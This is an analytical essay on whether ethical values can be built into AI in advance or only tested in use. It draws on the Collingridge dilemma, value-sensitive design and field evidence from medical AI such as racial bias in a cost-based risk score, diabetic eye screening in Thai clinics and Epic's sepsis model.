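# Can ethical values be designed into AI systems in advance, or must they be tested in practice? The limits of foresight, with medical AI as the test case

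## What is the disagreement about?

Writers on the ethics of technology disagree about when anyone can tell whether a new system serves values such as safety, fairness or privacy. Some hold that designers can secure those values *ex ante*, by building them in before the system is used. Others hold that a technology's social effects appear only *ex post*, once people are using it, so even a careful design is a guess about them. The dispute is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but many of its cases now involve AI, and some of the most instructive come from medicine.

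Suppose a company offers a hospital an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In laboratory tests on thousands of stored images, the tool did as well as experienced radiologists. Its makers checked that it worked equally well for men and women, and they left the final decision to the doctor. The hospital has to decide whether that is reason enough to start using it. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a tired doctor on a night shift reads the tool's answer before looking at the image, or when managers use the time saved to book more patients. The hospital could run a trial first, but that would cost money, and if the tool does help, patients who come in during the trial's first months may go without it.

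### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of the hospital's problem, known as the control dilemma or Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

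*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee smog or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but cars are hard to change because changing them means changing the many other things that now depend on them. Collingridge called the early difficulty of foreseeing effects the prediction horn, and the later difficulty of changing the technology the control horn. The extreme case of the control horn is what economists call lock-in, where switching is too burdensome for users even if something better exists.

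The dilemma holds only if there is no middle period in which people know enough to act and still can. Croy thinks there usually is one, and gives the example of the electric car in 1990. Whether or not it counted as a new technology, people had lived with cars for eighty years and could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. Foresight comes in degrees, and for most technologies it is partial. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also question the idea that politicians control a technology from outside. Researchers help shape it, and other people can examine the researchers' purposes while the work is going on, whatever its consequences turn out to be.

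Collingridge wrote about harmful effects and, as Liebert and Schmidt note, mentioned ethics only in passing. His dilemma extends to ethical values only if whether a system is ethically good depends on its effects. That is plainly true for safety. Other values depend at least partly on facts that anyone can check beforehand, such as whether the developers had permission to use the patient records they trained the tool on, or whether a doctor can inspect the grounds for a recommendation. So even if the dilemma is sound, it applies to some values much more than others.

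### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How serious the prediction problem is depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020) use three categories in *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the odds of each. Under strict uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the odds. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

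The X-ray tool involves all three. Missed tumours are a risk, because the tool's makers can measure how often it misses them on stored images like those it will be used on. Doctors may also come to rely on the tool and look less carefully themselves, which is a foreseeable outcome, but nobody knows how likely it is at this hospital. And there may be effects that no one has thought of.

Both sides largely accept the measurement of risk. They disagree about the other two conditions, and about whether more thought can reduce them or only experience can. Past cases give some support to each side. Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. No formal assessment had listed that harm as a possible risk, which seems to support those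 who distrust foresight. Yet Stirling also describes early warnings from dissenters that policy-makers passed over. Some of what officials later describe as ignorance was already known to someone but not used, and a wider search beforehand might have found it.

### Anticipation and incrementalism

One answer to the dilemma is to anticipate a technology's social effects before introducing it, and to design it accordingly. According to the textbook chapter *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* (Oxford University Press), the United States practised formal technology assessment of this kind between 1972 and 1995. Later versions moved the work closer to the designers. Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the values a technology affects and turning them into design requirements from the start. Responsible innovation, a movement that research funders in Europe and the United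 States took up, asks innovators to explore possible effects, listen to people outside the laboratory, reflect on their own motives, and change course in response.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls the aim laudable but doubts that it can be enough. Surprises remain likely however hard people try to anticipate them. Anticipation can also draw attention to scenarios that are morally thrilling but very improbable. An example from the early debate on nanotechnology is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the scenario, later conceded that it was unlikely and that other concerns deserved more attention.

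The other answer is incrementalism, which means introducing the technology in small, monitored, reversible steps and correcting it as effects appear. The idea comes mostly from political thought. The American philosopher John Dewey held that moral principles are hypotheses to test in new situations. Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a society tries a change in a limited part of itself and learns from the errors. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments lack the information to plan comprehensively and do better to "muddle through", with the people affected pushing back at each step.

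Drawing on Popper and Lindblom, Collingridge advised from the 1980 book through *The Management of Scale* (1992) that people give up on prediction and prefer *corrigible* decisions, meaning ones where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the cases Collingridge used as warnings, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. These projects had long lead times and large units that tied up a great deal of capital, so by the time anyone learned of an error, correcting it was ruinously expensive. Van de Poel, in the same tradition, describes the introduction of a technology whose effects are still largely unknown as a social experiment, which people should run deliberately and on ethical terms adapted from medical research.

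Croy's objection to Collingridge is, to my mind's eye of the hospital, the most damaging one.

Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires at least a rough forecast of how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge said nobody could make that forecast. Monitoring also requires foresight. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for measuring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it was the thing to measure. A hospital that plans to "watch how the tool does" must likewise anticipate what to count. Small steps can also be too slow. Genus and Stirling raise this problem about climate change, and it applies to any tool that would save lives if doctors had it sooner.

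So each answer needs something from the other, and most authors combine them. Responsible innovation includes responding to what happens later. Van de Poel expects people to make all reasonable efforts to foresee the effects of a technology and still treat its introduction as an experiment. Even Collingridge's advice is partly for designers, who have to build technology that others can reverse. The remaining dispute is about which tasks belong to which stage. For the X-ray tool, checking the training data and providing an off switch are clearly jobs for the designers. It is harder to place the question of whether doctors will stop examining the X-rays themselves. A psychologist might predict that they will, but only use will show how often it happens on these wards.

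### Why medicine is a good test case

Medical AI comes in four main kinds. Image readers look for signs of disease in scans, slides or photographs. Risk scores use a patient's records to estimate how likely some event is, such as a dangerous infection. Both usually serve as decision support, which means the software offers a prediction or recommendation and the clinician decides. Note-writing tools draft the record of a visit or a letter to the patient. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, for doctors and for patients.

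By late 2026 such tools are routine in the United States. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, has let about 1,600 of them onto the market, with radiology among the leading fields. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%. Between 28% and 30% used AI for each of several kinds of paperwork, including visit notes and discharge instructions, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November, according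 to a survey by Doximity, a company that sells such tools.

Medicine also has established ways to test whether something works. Suppose an AI tool reads scans from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a tumour. It flags 90 of those 100, so its *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it catches, is 90%. It correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears, is also 90%. Half of the 180 people it flags are ill. If both percentages held in a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 had a tumour, the tool would catch 9 tumours and raise 99 false alarms, so eleven out of twelve flagged patients would be healthy. A doctor there would have good reason to treat the same tool's warnings differently.

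Neither percentage shows whether patients end up better off. To find out, researchers run a *randomised trial*, in which they assign patients by chance to care with or without the tool and compare what happens to the two groups. Because chance alone formed the groups, a large difference between them is probably due to the tool. If 40 of 1,000 patients die with the tool and 50 of 1,000 die without it, the tool may have saved ten lives, but a difference of that size could easily be luck. Trials that count deaths therefore need a lot of patients.

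Drug makers routinely have to run trials of this sort, but makers of medical AI mostly do not. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Lunde could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, with or without random assignment. Three devices had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but it would need to have missed hundreds to change the overall finding. The lack of trials is partly because makers usually bring a device to market by showing that it resembles one already on sale.

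In 2019, Sparrow and Hatherley wrote in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that there was more excitement about diagnostic AI than actual use. They added that few of the promising results had clinical validation, which is evidence that a tool performs as claimed on patients like those it will be used on. Diagnostic AI is now more widely used, but their point about evidence still largely holds.

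Medicine is a useful test case because it has both a strong tradition of testing and a large number of untested products, so researchers can compare what designers expected with what trials and clinics later showed. It is also a comparatively easy case for foresight. Van de Poel points out that in clinical experiments the risks usually fall on individuals and the possible effects are at least known, whereas other technologies can cause collective harms that nobody has identified. If foresight fails in medicine, it is therefore unlikely to do better elsewhere, but success in medicine would be weaker evidence that it works elsewhere.

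The speed of adoption also matters because it determines how long Croy's middle period lasts. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes research on OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions. Its monthly users in the study rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside the clinician's own specialty. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, said there was limited information on how many doctors use AI, what they use it for and how it affects patients; the study addressed the first two questions.

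## How are values designed into an AI system in advance?

Value-sensitive design is the best-known method for building values into a technology in advance. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it for computer systems in the 1990s, and Friedman and David Hendry set it out at length in *Value Sensitive Design* (2019). They start from the claim that technology is not neutral. The same people will behave differently with different designs, so whoever chooses the design has some influence over the results and ought to use that influence deliberately.

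Imagine a company developing a classifier for skin cancer. A family doctor photographs a patient's mole, and the software estimates the probability that the mole is a melanoma, a dangerous cancer that is usually curable if doctors catch it early. The doctor then decides whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The company wants the tool to be fair, but has not yet worked out what that involves.

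### Three investigations

*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) describes the method as three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Direct stakeholders are the people who interact with the system, here the doctor and the patient. Indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without interacting with it, such as the dermatologists who receive the referrals and the patients with other skin diseases who will wait longer if referrals double. In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys, workshops and prototype tests to find out what all these people experience and care about. In the technical investigation, they study which features of the technology would support or undermine the values.

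*Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) uses the example of a health app to show that the conceptual part can change the product a great deal. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a database of what each user has agreed to share and a screen where users can change their minds. Privacy can also mean that information goes only where the social context makes it appropriate. For example, most people will tell their doctor things they would not tell their employer. Designers who hold this view have to establish such norms beforehand and build the app to follow them.

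Designers are supposed to repeat the investigations, in whatever order suits the project. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Friedman and colleagues about cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors. The designers first analysed the values involved in informed consent. They then developed browser features to support those values, checked empirically whether the features did so, and refined them.

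Value-sensitive design is often described as "top-down". Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, use the term to mean that the work moves from intended ethical effects to technical specifications. Designers still use evidence, since they consult people throughout and may rethink the values in response. However, they lack evidence about the finished tool in ordinary use.

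Pozzi and Tacq also point out that many technologies have no clear starting point. Their example is software that predicts a patient's risk of opioid misuse, partly from factors such as criminal history or past sexual assault. It grew out of simpler record-keeping systems, so its designers never had a chance to set its values from scratch. A doctor who trusts the score may now disbelieve a patient who is telling the truth. For such cases, Pozzi and Tacq take up a proposal to add a fourth step, reflexivity, in which people keep asking during use whether the system still serves its values. If it does not, they repeat the other three steps.

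### From a value to a number

Engineers cannot program "fairness" as it stands. Van de Poel's tool for making it concrete is the *values hierarchy*. Norms state what a value requires in a particular setting, and design requirements turn the norms into something that engineers can build and check. For the imaginary classifier, with invented figures, the hierarchy might look like this:

| Level | Skin-cancer classifier |
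|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Norm | The tool should detect melanoma equally well on all skin tones |
| Design requirements | Sensitivity of at least 90% in each skin-tone group; at least 300 melanomas from each group among the test images, and a minimum share of each group among the training images |

Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for. This is useful for an existing system whose values nobody wrote down.

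The quota for test images comes from simple statistics. If the test set has only 30 melanomas on dark skin and the tool finds 27, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. If it finds 270 out of 300, the plausible range narrows to 86% to 93%. Melanoma is much rarer on dark skin, so the quota may be one of the project's most expensive requirements.

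Each step down also involves choices that the level above leaves open. A company could achieve "equal" detection by making the tool worse on light skin, which is why the requirement sets a minimum. It could also reach the minimum on dark skin by making the tool raise alarms more readily there. Suppose this lowers specificity from 90% to 70% for patients with dark skin. Among 1,000 such patients, 10 of whom have melanoma, false alarms would rise from 99 to 297. The tool would detect cancer equally well in both groups, but patients with dark skin would get three times as many needless referrals, and further measurement of the tool cannot settle whether that is fair.

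In slides on the website of KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel asks whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value, which he calls the question of adequacy. He is wary of standard fairness metrics because they leave out important parts of fairness, such as whether the procedure was just.

Values can also conflict. Collecting more photographs of patients with dark skin helps fairness but may threaten privacy. Van de Poel lists four ways to respond. Designers can weigh the values on a common scale, as in cost–benefit analysis, or they can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can specify one of the values differently but still adequately, for instance by giving patients control over their photographs instead of collecting fewer. Or they can invent something that removes the conflict. When stakeholders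 disagree, they can also bargain, though van de Poel warns that the most powerful may settle on a design that suits them but is morally unacceptable.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

A company may do all this carefully and still fail, so Van de Poel distinguishes between the values designers *intend*, the values a technology *embodies* and the values people *realise* by using it. A technology embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of its design. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, although its designers intended it to. A bread knife does not embody killing, even though someone could kill with it, because nobody designed it for that.

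The distinction between intended, embodied and realised values helps to identify what has gone wrong. If the classifier misses melanomas on dark skin even when doctors follow the instructions, it does not embody the fairness the company intended, and the company has to change the design. If it works well under the recommended lighting but doctors use it in dim rooms, the tool embodies fairness but the clinics fail to realise it, and better lamps may be enough to fix the problem. If nobody had considered the harm, designers may have to add a new value to their list.

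This account has trouble with a recommendation system that steadily pushes its users towards one-sided information, though nobody meant it to. It implies that the system does not embody a bad value, since nobody designed it for one. Van de Poel replies that once such harm occurs systematically, designers can no longer excuse it as unintended and have a duty to redesign the system. That seems right, but it means some of a designer's obligations arise only after the system is in use.

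Machine learning makes it harder to know which values a system embodies. Programmers wrote the rules of older software, whereas a trained system extracts patterns from examples, including patterns nobody would have chosen. If most of the melanoma photographs used to train a classifier came from specialist clinics that place a ruler beside the mole, the classifier may learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. A system that keeps learning after release may also lose a value it once embodied. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that AI systems are for this reason more prone to unintended consequences than traditional ones, and harder to control.

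How far this applies to medicine depends on the product. In *Responsibility beyond design*, Sand, Duran and Jongsma (2021) wrote that developers of diagnostic AI were not then making tools that learn continuously. They added that even a fixed tool will probably need software updates, which are not guaranteed to improve it. Van de Poel advises designers to also consider the rules and people around the software. A hospital rule that doctors must examine the mole themselves before opening the app can serve patient safety at least as well as a change to the code.

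### Ethicists in the team, ethics in the software

Most developers have no systematic training in ethics, and lists of principles do not make up for that. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, cite a count of 84 such lists for AI. They propose that an ethicist work with the developers of medical AI from initial planning to release, because design decisions largely determine the product before clinical testing begins. Ideally the ethicist is a permanent member of the team. They base this role on the work of Jeantine Lunshof, who has spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attends lab meetings, helps to draft research protocols and co-authors papers. A company with less money could have an outside ethicist join its regular meetings. McLennan and colleagues reject calling in an ethicist only when developers notice a problem, because developers may overlook problems.

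Embedded ethics resembles responsible innovation, but McLennan and colleagues do not want the ethicist to govern the technology, help make it marketable, or even assume that technology is the best solution. They want ethicists to state which ethical theory they base their advice on and why that theory suits the project.

The weak point, they acknowledge, is that the ethicist may lack power. Under one arrangement they consider, the lead developer makes the final decision, and the ethicist may be easy to overrule when investors have put in a lot of money. They recommend agreeing at the start on a procedure for handling disagreements, but this will help only if the company follows it even when doing so is expensive.

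In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) want to build some of the ethicist's work into the software. They consider AI agents that could make clinical decisions with little or no human oversight at the time. In their fictional case, an agent manages the care of a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has already had two lines of treatment and wants to continue aggressive therapy. If the agent recommends palliative care, it puts the patient's wishes second, but if it gives a third line of treatment, the patient may die of the toxic effects.

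The proposal has six measures. A separate "ethical reasoning module" would review the agent's decisions and record the trade-offs. High-risk or irreversible steps would trigger human intervention, and the agent would have to consult an updatable profile of the patient's beliefs and wishes. Hospital ethics committees would get tools and training for reviewing agents, and an international consortium would maintain a public collection of ethical test cases. The sixth measure is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which real clinics would use the agent for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

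Bisson and colleagues call all this ethics-by-design, though a sandbox is a test on real patients and so belongs at least partly to testing in practice. They report no test of the framework itself. The patient profile and the rule about human intervention look the most dependable, because a hospital can check whether the profile was up to date and whether a human stepped in. The reasoning module is riskier. If it and the agent are similar language models, they may make the same mistakes, and a fluent written justification could make a bad decision harder to spot.

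### How much has health AI used the method?

Published uses of value-sensitive design in health AI are scarce. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2024) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers from 2022 to January 2024. They looked for any element of the method, whether or not the researchers used its name. Of the 819 papers they found, nine qualified for full review. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two reached the prototyping stage.

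The values in the nine studies mostly concerned individual users and professionals, and trust came up most often. Societal values such as equity and justice got little attention. In one of the studies, Helenason and colleagues examined decision support for detecting melanoma. They interviewed 15 primary care doctors and had 25 assess images. The doctors were more accurate with the tool's help, and they said that evidence of its accuracy would make them trust it more. But Long and colleagues' summary of the study lists doctors as the only stakeholders and trust as the only value. Such a study can help a company get its tool adopted, but it does little to help decide whether the tool treats patients fairly.

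Another of the nine studies, by Cagliero and colleagues, concerned software that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that clinicians can talk with them about the care they would want. Interviews with 17 patients, clinicians and designers revealed five points on which their values conflicted, including who should see the prediction. In response, the design team decided to examine other ways of fitting the tool into clinical work, and to make clear that the prediction served only to find patients who needed such a conversation. A test of the model's accuracy would probably not have raised either issue.

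Cociancig and Heuer looked beyond medicine and found 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any of them. Most of the values came from the literature or the researchers' own outlook, and fewer came from stakeholders. Researchers tended to write that they had "translated" values into requirements without explaining how, although different translations were usually possible.

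These reviews cover published research, and companies may do more than they publish. Cociancig and Heuer also excluded studies that altered the method. Still, only one of 37 studies reported any repetition, which is a bad sign because defenders of the method rely on repetition to answer the criticism that early judgements about values are guesswork. Neither review compared finished products, so they provide no evidence that tools designed this way are safer or fairer than others.

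### Why somebody has to choose early

The argument for early design is still strong, regardless of how well it has been done so far. Some value choices come before any test, and a team that doesn't make them deliberately will make them by accident. For the skin-cancer classifier, these choices include the training data, the prediction target and the decision threshold.

If nine in ten training photographs show light skin, the company has in effect decided that the tool will learn to recognise cancer best on light skin. The company also makes an ethical choice when it decides what the tool should predict, although that choice looks more technical. It could train the tool to predict which moles a laboratory confirmed as melanoma, or which moles a dermatologist thought suspicious. Training on dermatologists' judgments copies their habits, including any tendency to overlook the disease in some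 patients. Laboratory results are a better target, but they exist only for people whose doctors took a sample.

The threshold is the probability at which the tool recommends a referral. Let *p* be the probability that a mole is a melanoma, *M* the harm of missing one and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If the tool's probabilities are accurate, a referral does less expected harm than no referral when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should recommend referral at about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold should be about 9%. Any threshold implies such a ratio, even if the engineer who set it only wanted a good benchmark score.

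A trial could show how many cancers doctors find and how many healthy people they refer with the threshold at 2%, but not how many needless referrals are acceptable to find one more cancer. Someone would also have to pick a threshold before the trial could begin. In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) criticize relying on design but accept that developers must deal with some problems themselves. Doctors who use a tool responsibly still cannot undo a privacy violation its developers committed when obtaining the data.

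So even people who rely on testing need good design first. This does not mean good design is enough, and critics add that designers may never get the knowledge they need.

### Preferences and moral reasons

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits has argued that value-sensitive design confuses what people want with what is right. In a passage that Conwill and colleagues quote, she says that designers who get their values by asking stakeholders cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". For example, if the company surveyed a town where nearly everyone has light skin, most people might prefer a cheap classifier to one that works equally well for everybody, but their preference would not make the cheap classifier fair.

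Van de Poel agrees that designers should ask whether there are good reasons to pursue stakeholders' values, rather than accept those values without question. Designers should do this in a shared moral discussion, because neither they nor their clients are entitled to decide alone. This answer is reasonable, but it would be more helpful if it included a way to tell when such a discussion has reached the right result.

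Manders-Huits proposes adding an explicit ethical theory as a remedy. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes how Aimee van Wynsberghe did this for healthcare robots, using an ethics of care built on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* presents another version, based on the idea that what matters is what people are actually able to do and be. Conwill and colleagues drew on Catholic Social Teaching to find good designs for social media.

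An ethical theory does give designers grounds for overruling a preference, but different theories may overrule different preferences. Friedman and Hendry declined to adopt one because moral philosophers disagree so much. This disagreement doesn't always matter, because people can agree on what to do for different reasons. Van de Poel borrows John Rawls's term for this, an *overlapping consensus*. A utilitarian and a Catholic could both support a minimum sensitivity for every skin tone, but they might find it harder to agree on an AI agent that decides when to stop cancer treatment.

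Manders-Huits is right about any team that takes its requirements directly from a survey, but her objection is not a reason to prefer testing in practice. The people running a trial also have to decide which outcomes matter, and a finding that doctors and patients like the tool is still a fact about their preferences.

### Does ethical design displace the doctor's judgement?

Gundersen and Bærøe worry mainly about who does the moral thinking, and they compare four models. Under the ordinary evidence model, doctors treat an AI result much like any other test result and are responsible for using it ethically. Under the ethical design model, developers encode the values in the software. Gundersen and Bærøe illustrate this with *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), in which computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth propose building precise definitions of fairness and privacy into algorithms.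 Under the collaborative model, doctors, developers and ethicists share the work during both design and use. The public deliberation model adds policymakers and the general public when a technology would fundamentally change the relationship between doctors and patients.

Gundersen and Bærøe judge the models by how well each protects shared decision-making, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient's values help decide between them. Suppose the company has set the classifier's threshold at 2% to miss very few cancers. One patient has had several needless biopsies and would accept a slightly higher risk to avoid another. A second patient is frightened and wants everything checked. Both patients' moles scored 3%, but if the app displays only "refer" or "do not refer", the doctor cannot see the scores and has little to discuss with either patient. Gundersen and Bærøe add that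 doctors who believe a tool to be ethically designed may see no need for further moral reflection.

This is a good argument against the view that ethical design is sufficient, but value-sensitive designers need not hold that view. Van de Poel himself calls for monitoring after release, partly because values may change. Design can also fix some of the problem. The app could show the probability and let the clinic choose the threshold, which would return the judgement to doctors, though they could also get it wrong.

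Gundersen and Bærøe favour the collaborative model for most medical AI. Doctors would tell developers how many false alarms are tolerable in a given task, and developers would explain to doctors what it means when the software gives a 70% probability of pneumonia. Doctors would also report how the tool affected their practice. Gundersen and Bærøe do not explain how to organise this reporting, which may well be the hardest part because it takes doctors' time and mostly benefits other people.

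Sand and colleagues ask more of doctors, arguing that even the best-designed tool will perform badly if its users are unskilled. They note that a list of ten professional activities for trainee radiologists mentions no relevant technical skills, and they would add six competencies. Doctors should tell patients how uncertain an AI result is, judge whether it is plausible, and understand the data that went into it. They should also remember that a tool trained to find one disease cannot rule out others, monitor the tool's accuracy over time, and watch for a decline in their own skill.

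That last duty is hard to reconcile with the reason for buying the tool. Radiologists maintain their skill by reading many images, but the tool saves time by reading images for them. Sand and colleagues accept that doctors will have to keep practising, which uses up some of the time saved. The makers of the skin-cancer app could help by hiding its estimate until the doctor has entered a judgement. Doctors might then examine the mole properly, or they might enter any answer just to move on, and the company would have to study the app's use in clinics to find out.

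## What did use in clinics reveal that design and laboratory tests had missed?

Six cases show what researchers found when medical AI tools were used with real patients in clinics. They are not a random sample, because a tool that works well rarely gets a paper of its own. The cases are therefore more useful for showing how medical AI goes wrong than how often. The first three, from 2018 to 2021, are now historical, although a successor to the third tool is running in hundreds of hospitals.

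### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many large American health systems offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, but they cannot offer it to everyone, so they use software to pick out the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program of this kind. Health systems and insurers were applying such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited in the paper. The program gave each patient a risk score and automatically put forward those at or above the 97th percentile for the extra help. For patients from the 55th to the 96th percentile, the decision depended partly on their doctor.

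The developers chose to have the program predict the cost of each patient's care. Insurers record that cost, but nobody records how much care each patient needs. Sick people also tend to cost more, and by some measures of predictive accuracy, cost looked like an effective proxy for health.

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm directly and mostly have to infer how it works from its results. Obermeyer and colleagues had data that showed what the program was predicting, and they compared its scores with patients' medical records. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

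The disparity arose because the United States spends less on Black patients, who have less access to care, than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two people have the same heart disease and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, and the other cannot easily get appointments and costs $7,000. A program that predicted both costs perfectly would rank the first patient higher. Greater accuracy would not have helped, and a developer who tested only how well the program predicted costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

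*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. This algorithm's bias did extend beyond that centre. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. Obermeyer and colleagues also developed a corrected version that was much fairer.

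### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Google had built a deep-learning system that could read the photographs on the spot.

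The system had done well before it was used in clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. This was a better laboratory test than most, because the photographs came from the country where Google meant to use the system. But all of them were gradable, meaning clear enough to read, and a clinic also has to deal with patients whose photographs are not.

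Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in use in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google did this research with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could properly darken, and nurses had long queues to work through. The software also had to send each picture over the internet for analysis, so a slow connection held up the queue.

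The rejections followed from a cautious design. Rejecting a photograph instead of guessing protects patients from a false all-clear, so it looks like the safe choice before the system is in use. In the clinics, a rejection could require sending the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which meant travel and a lost day's work. Nurses found rejections especially frustrating when they thought they could see that the eye was healthy. Beede and colleagues report, however, that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, even though most felt comfortable saying whether disease was present.

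A later and much larger field study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, covered 7,651 patients screened at Thai primary care clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its reading and referral advice during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safety measure. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease.

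That result is consistent with the earlier one. Clinics referred 2,412 of the patients, nearly a third, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor vision as well as disease. A system can be right about nearly every eye it reads and still make many people travel because it could not read theirs. The field study also measured how well the system classified eyes, but it did not establish whether fewer people lost their sight.

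NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* quotes Beede as saying that drawing on diverse perspectives during design is only one part of introducing a health technology. She said developers should also evaluate it in real clinics before deploying it widely.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital record and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals had the model by 2021.

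Epic measured its sepsis model by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have 1. Epic reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. When Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients in 2021, they got 0.63.

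Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that researchers reviewed about 38,500 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, in 2,552 of which the patient had sepsis. At the alert threshold the hospital was using, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. It raised about 6,900 alerts to find about 840 cases, and missed about 1,700. The cases that matter most are the ones clinicians overlook, but only 7% of the sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and clinicians had missed.

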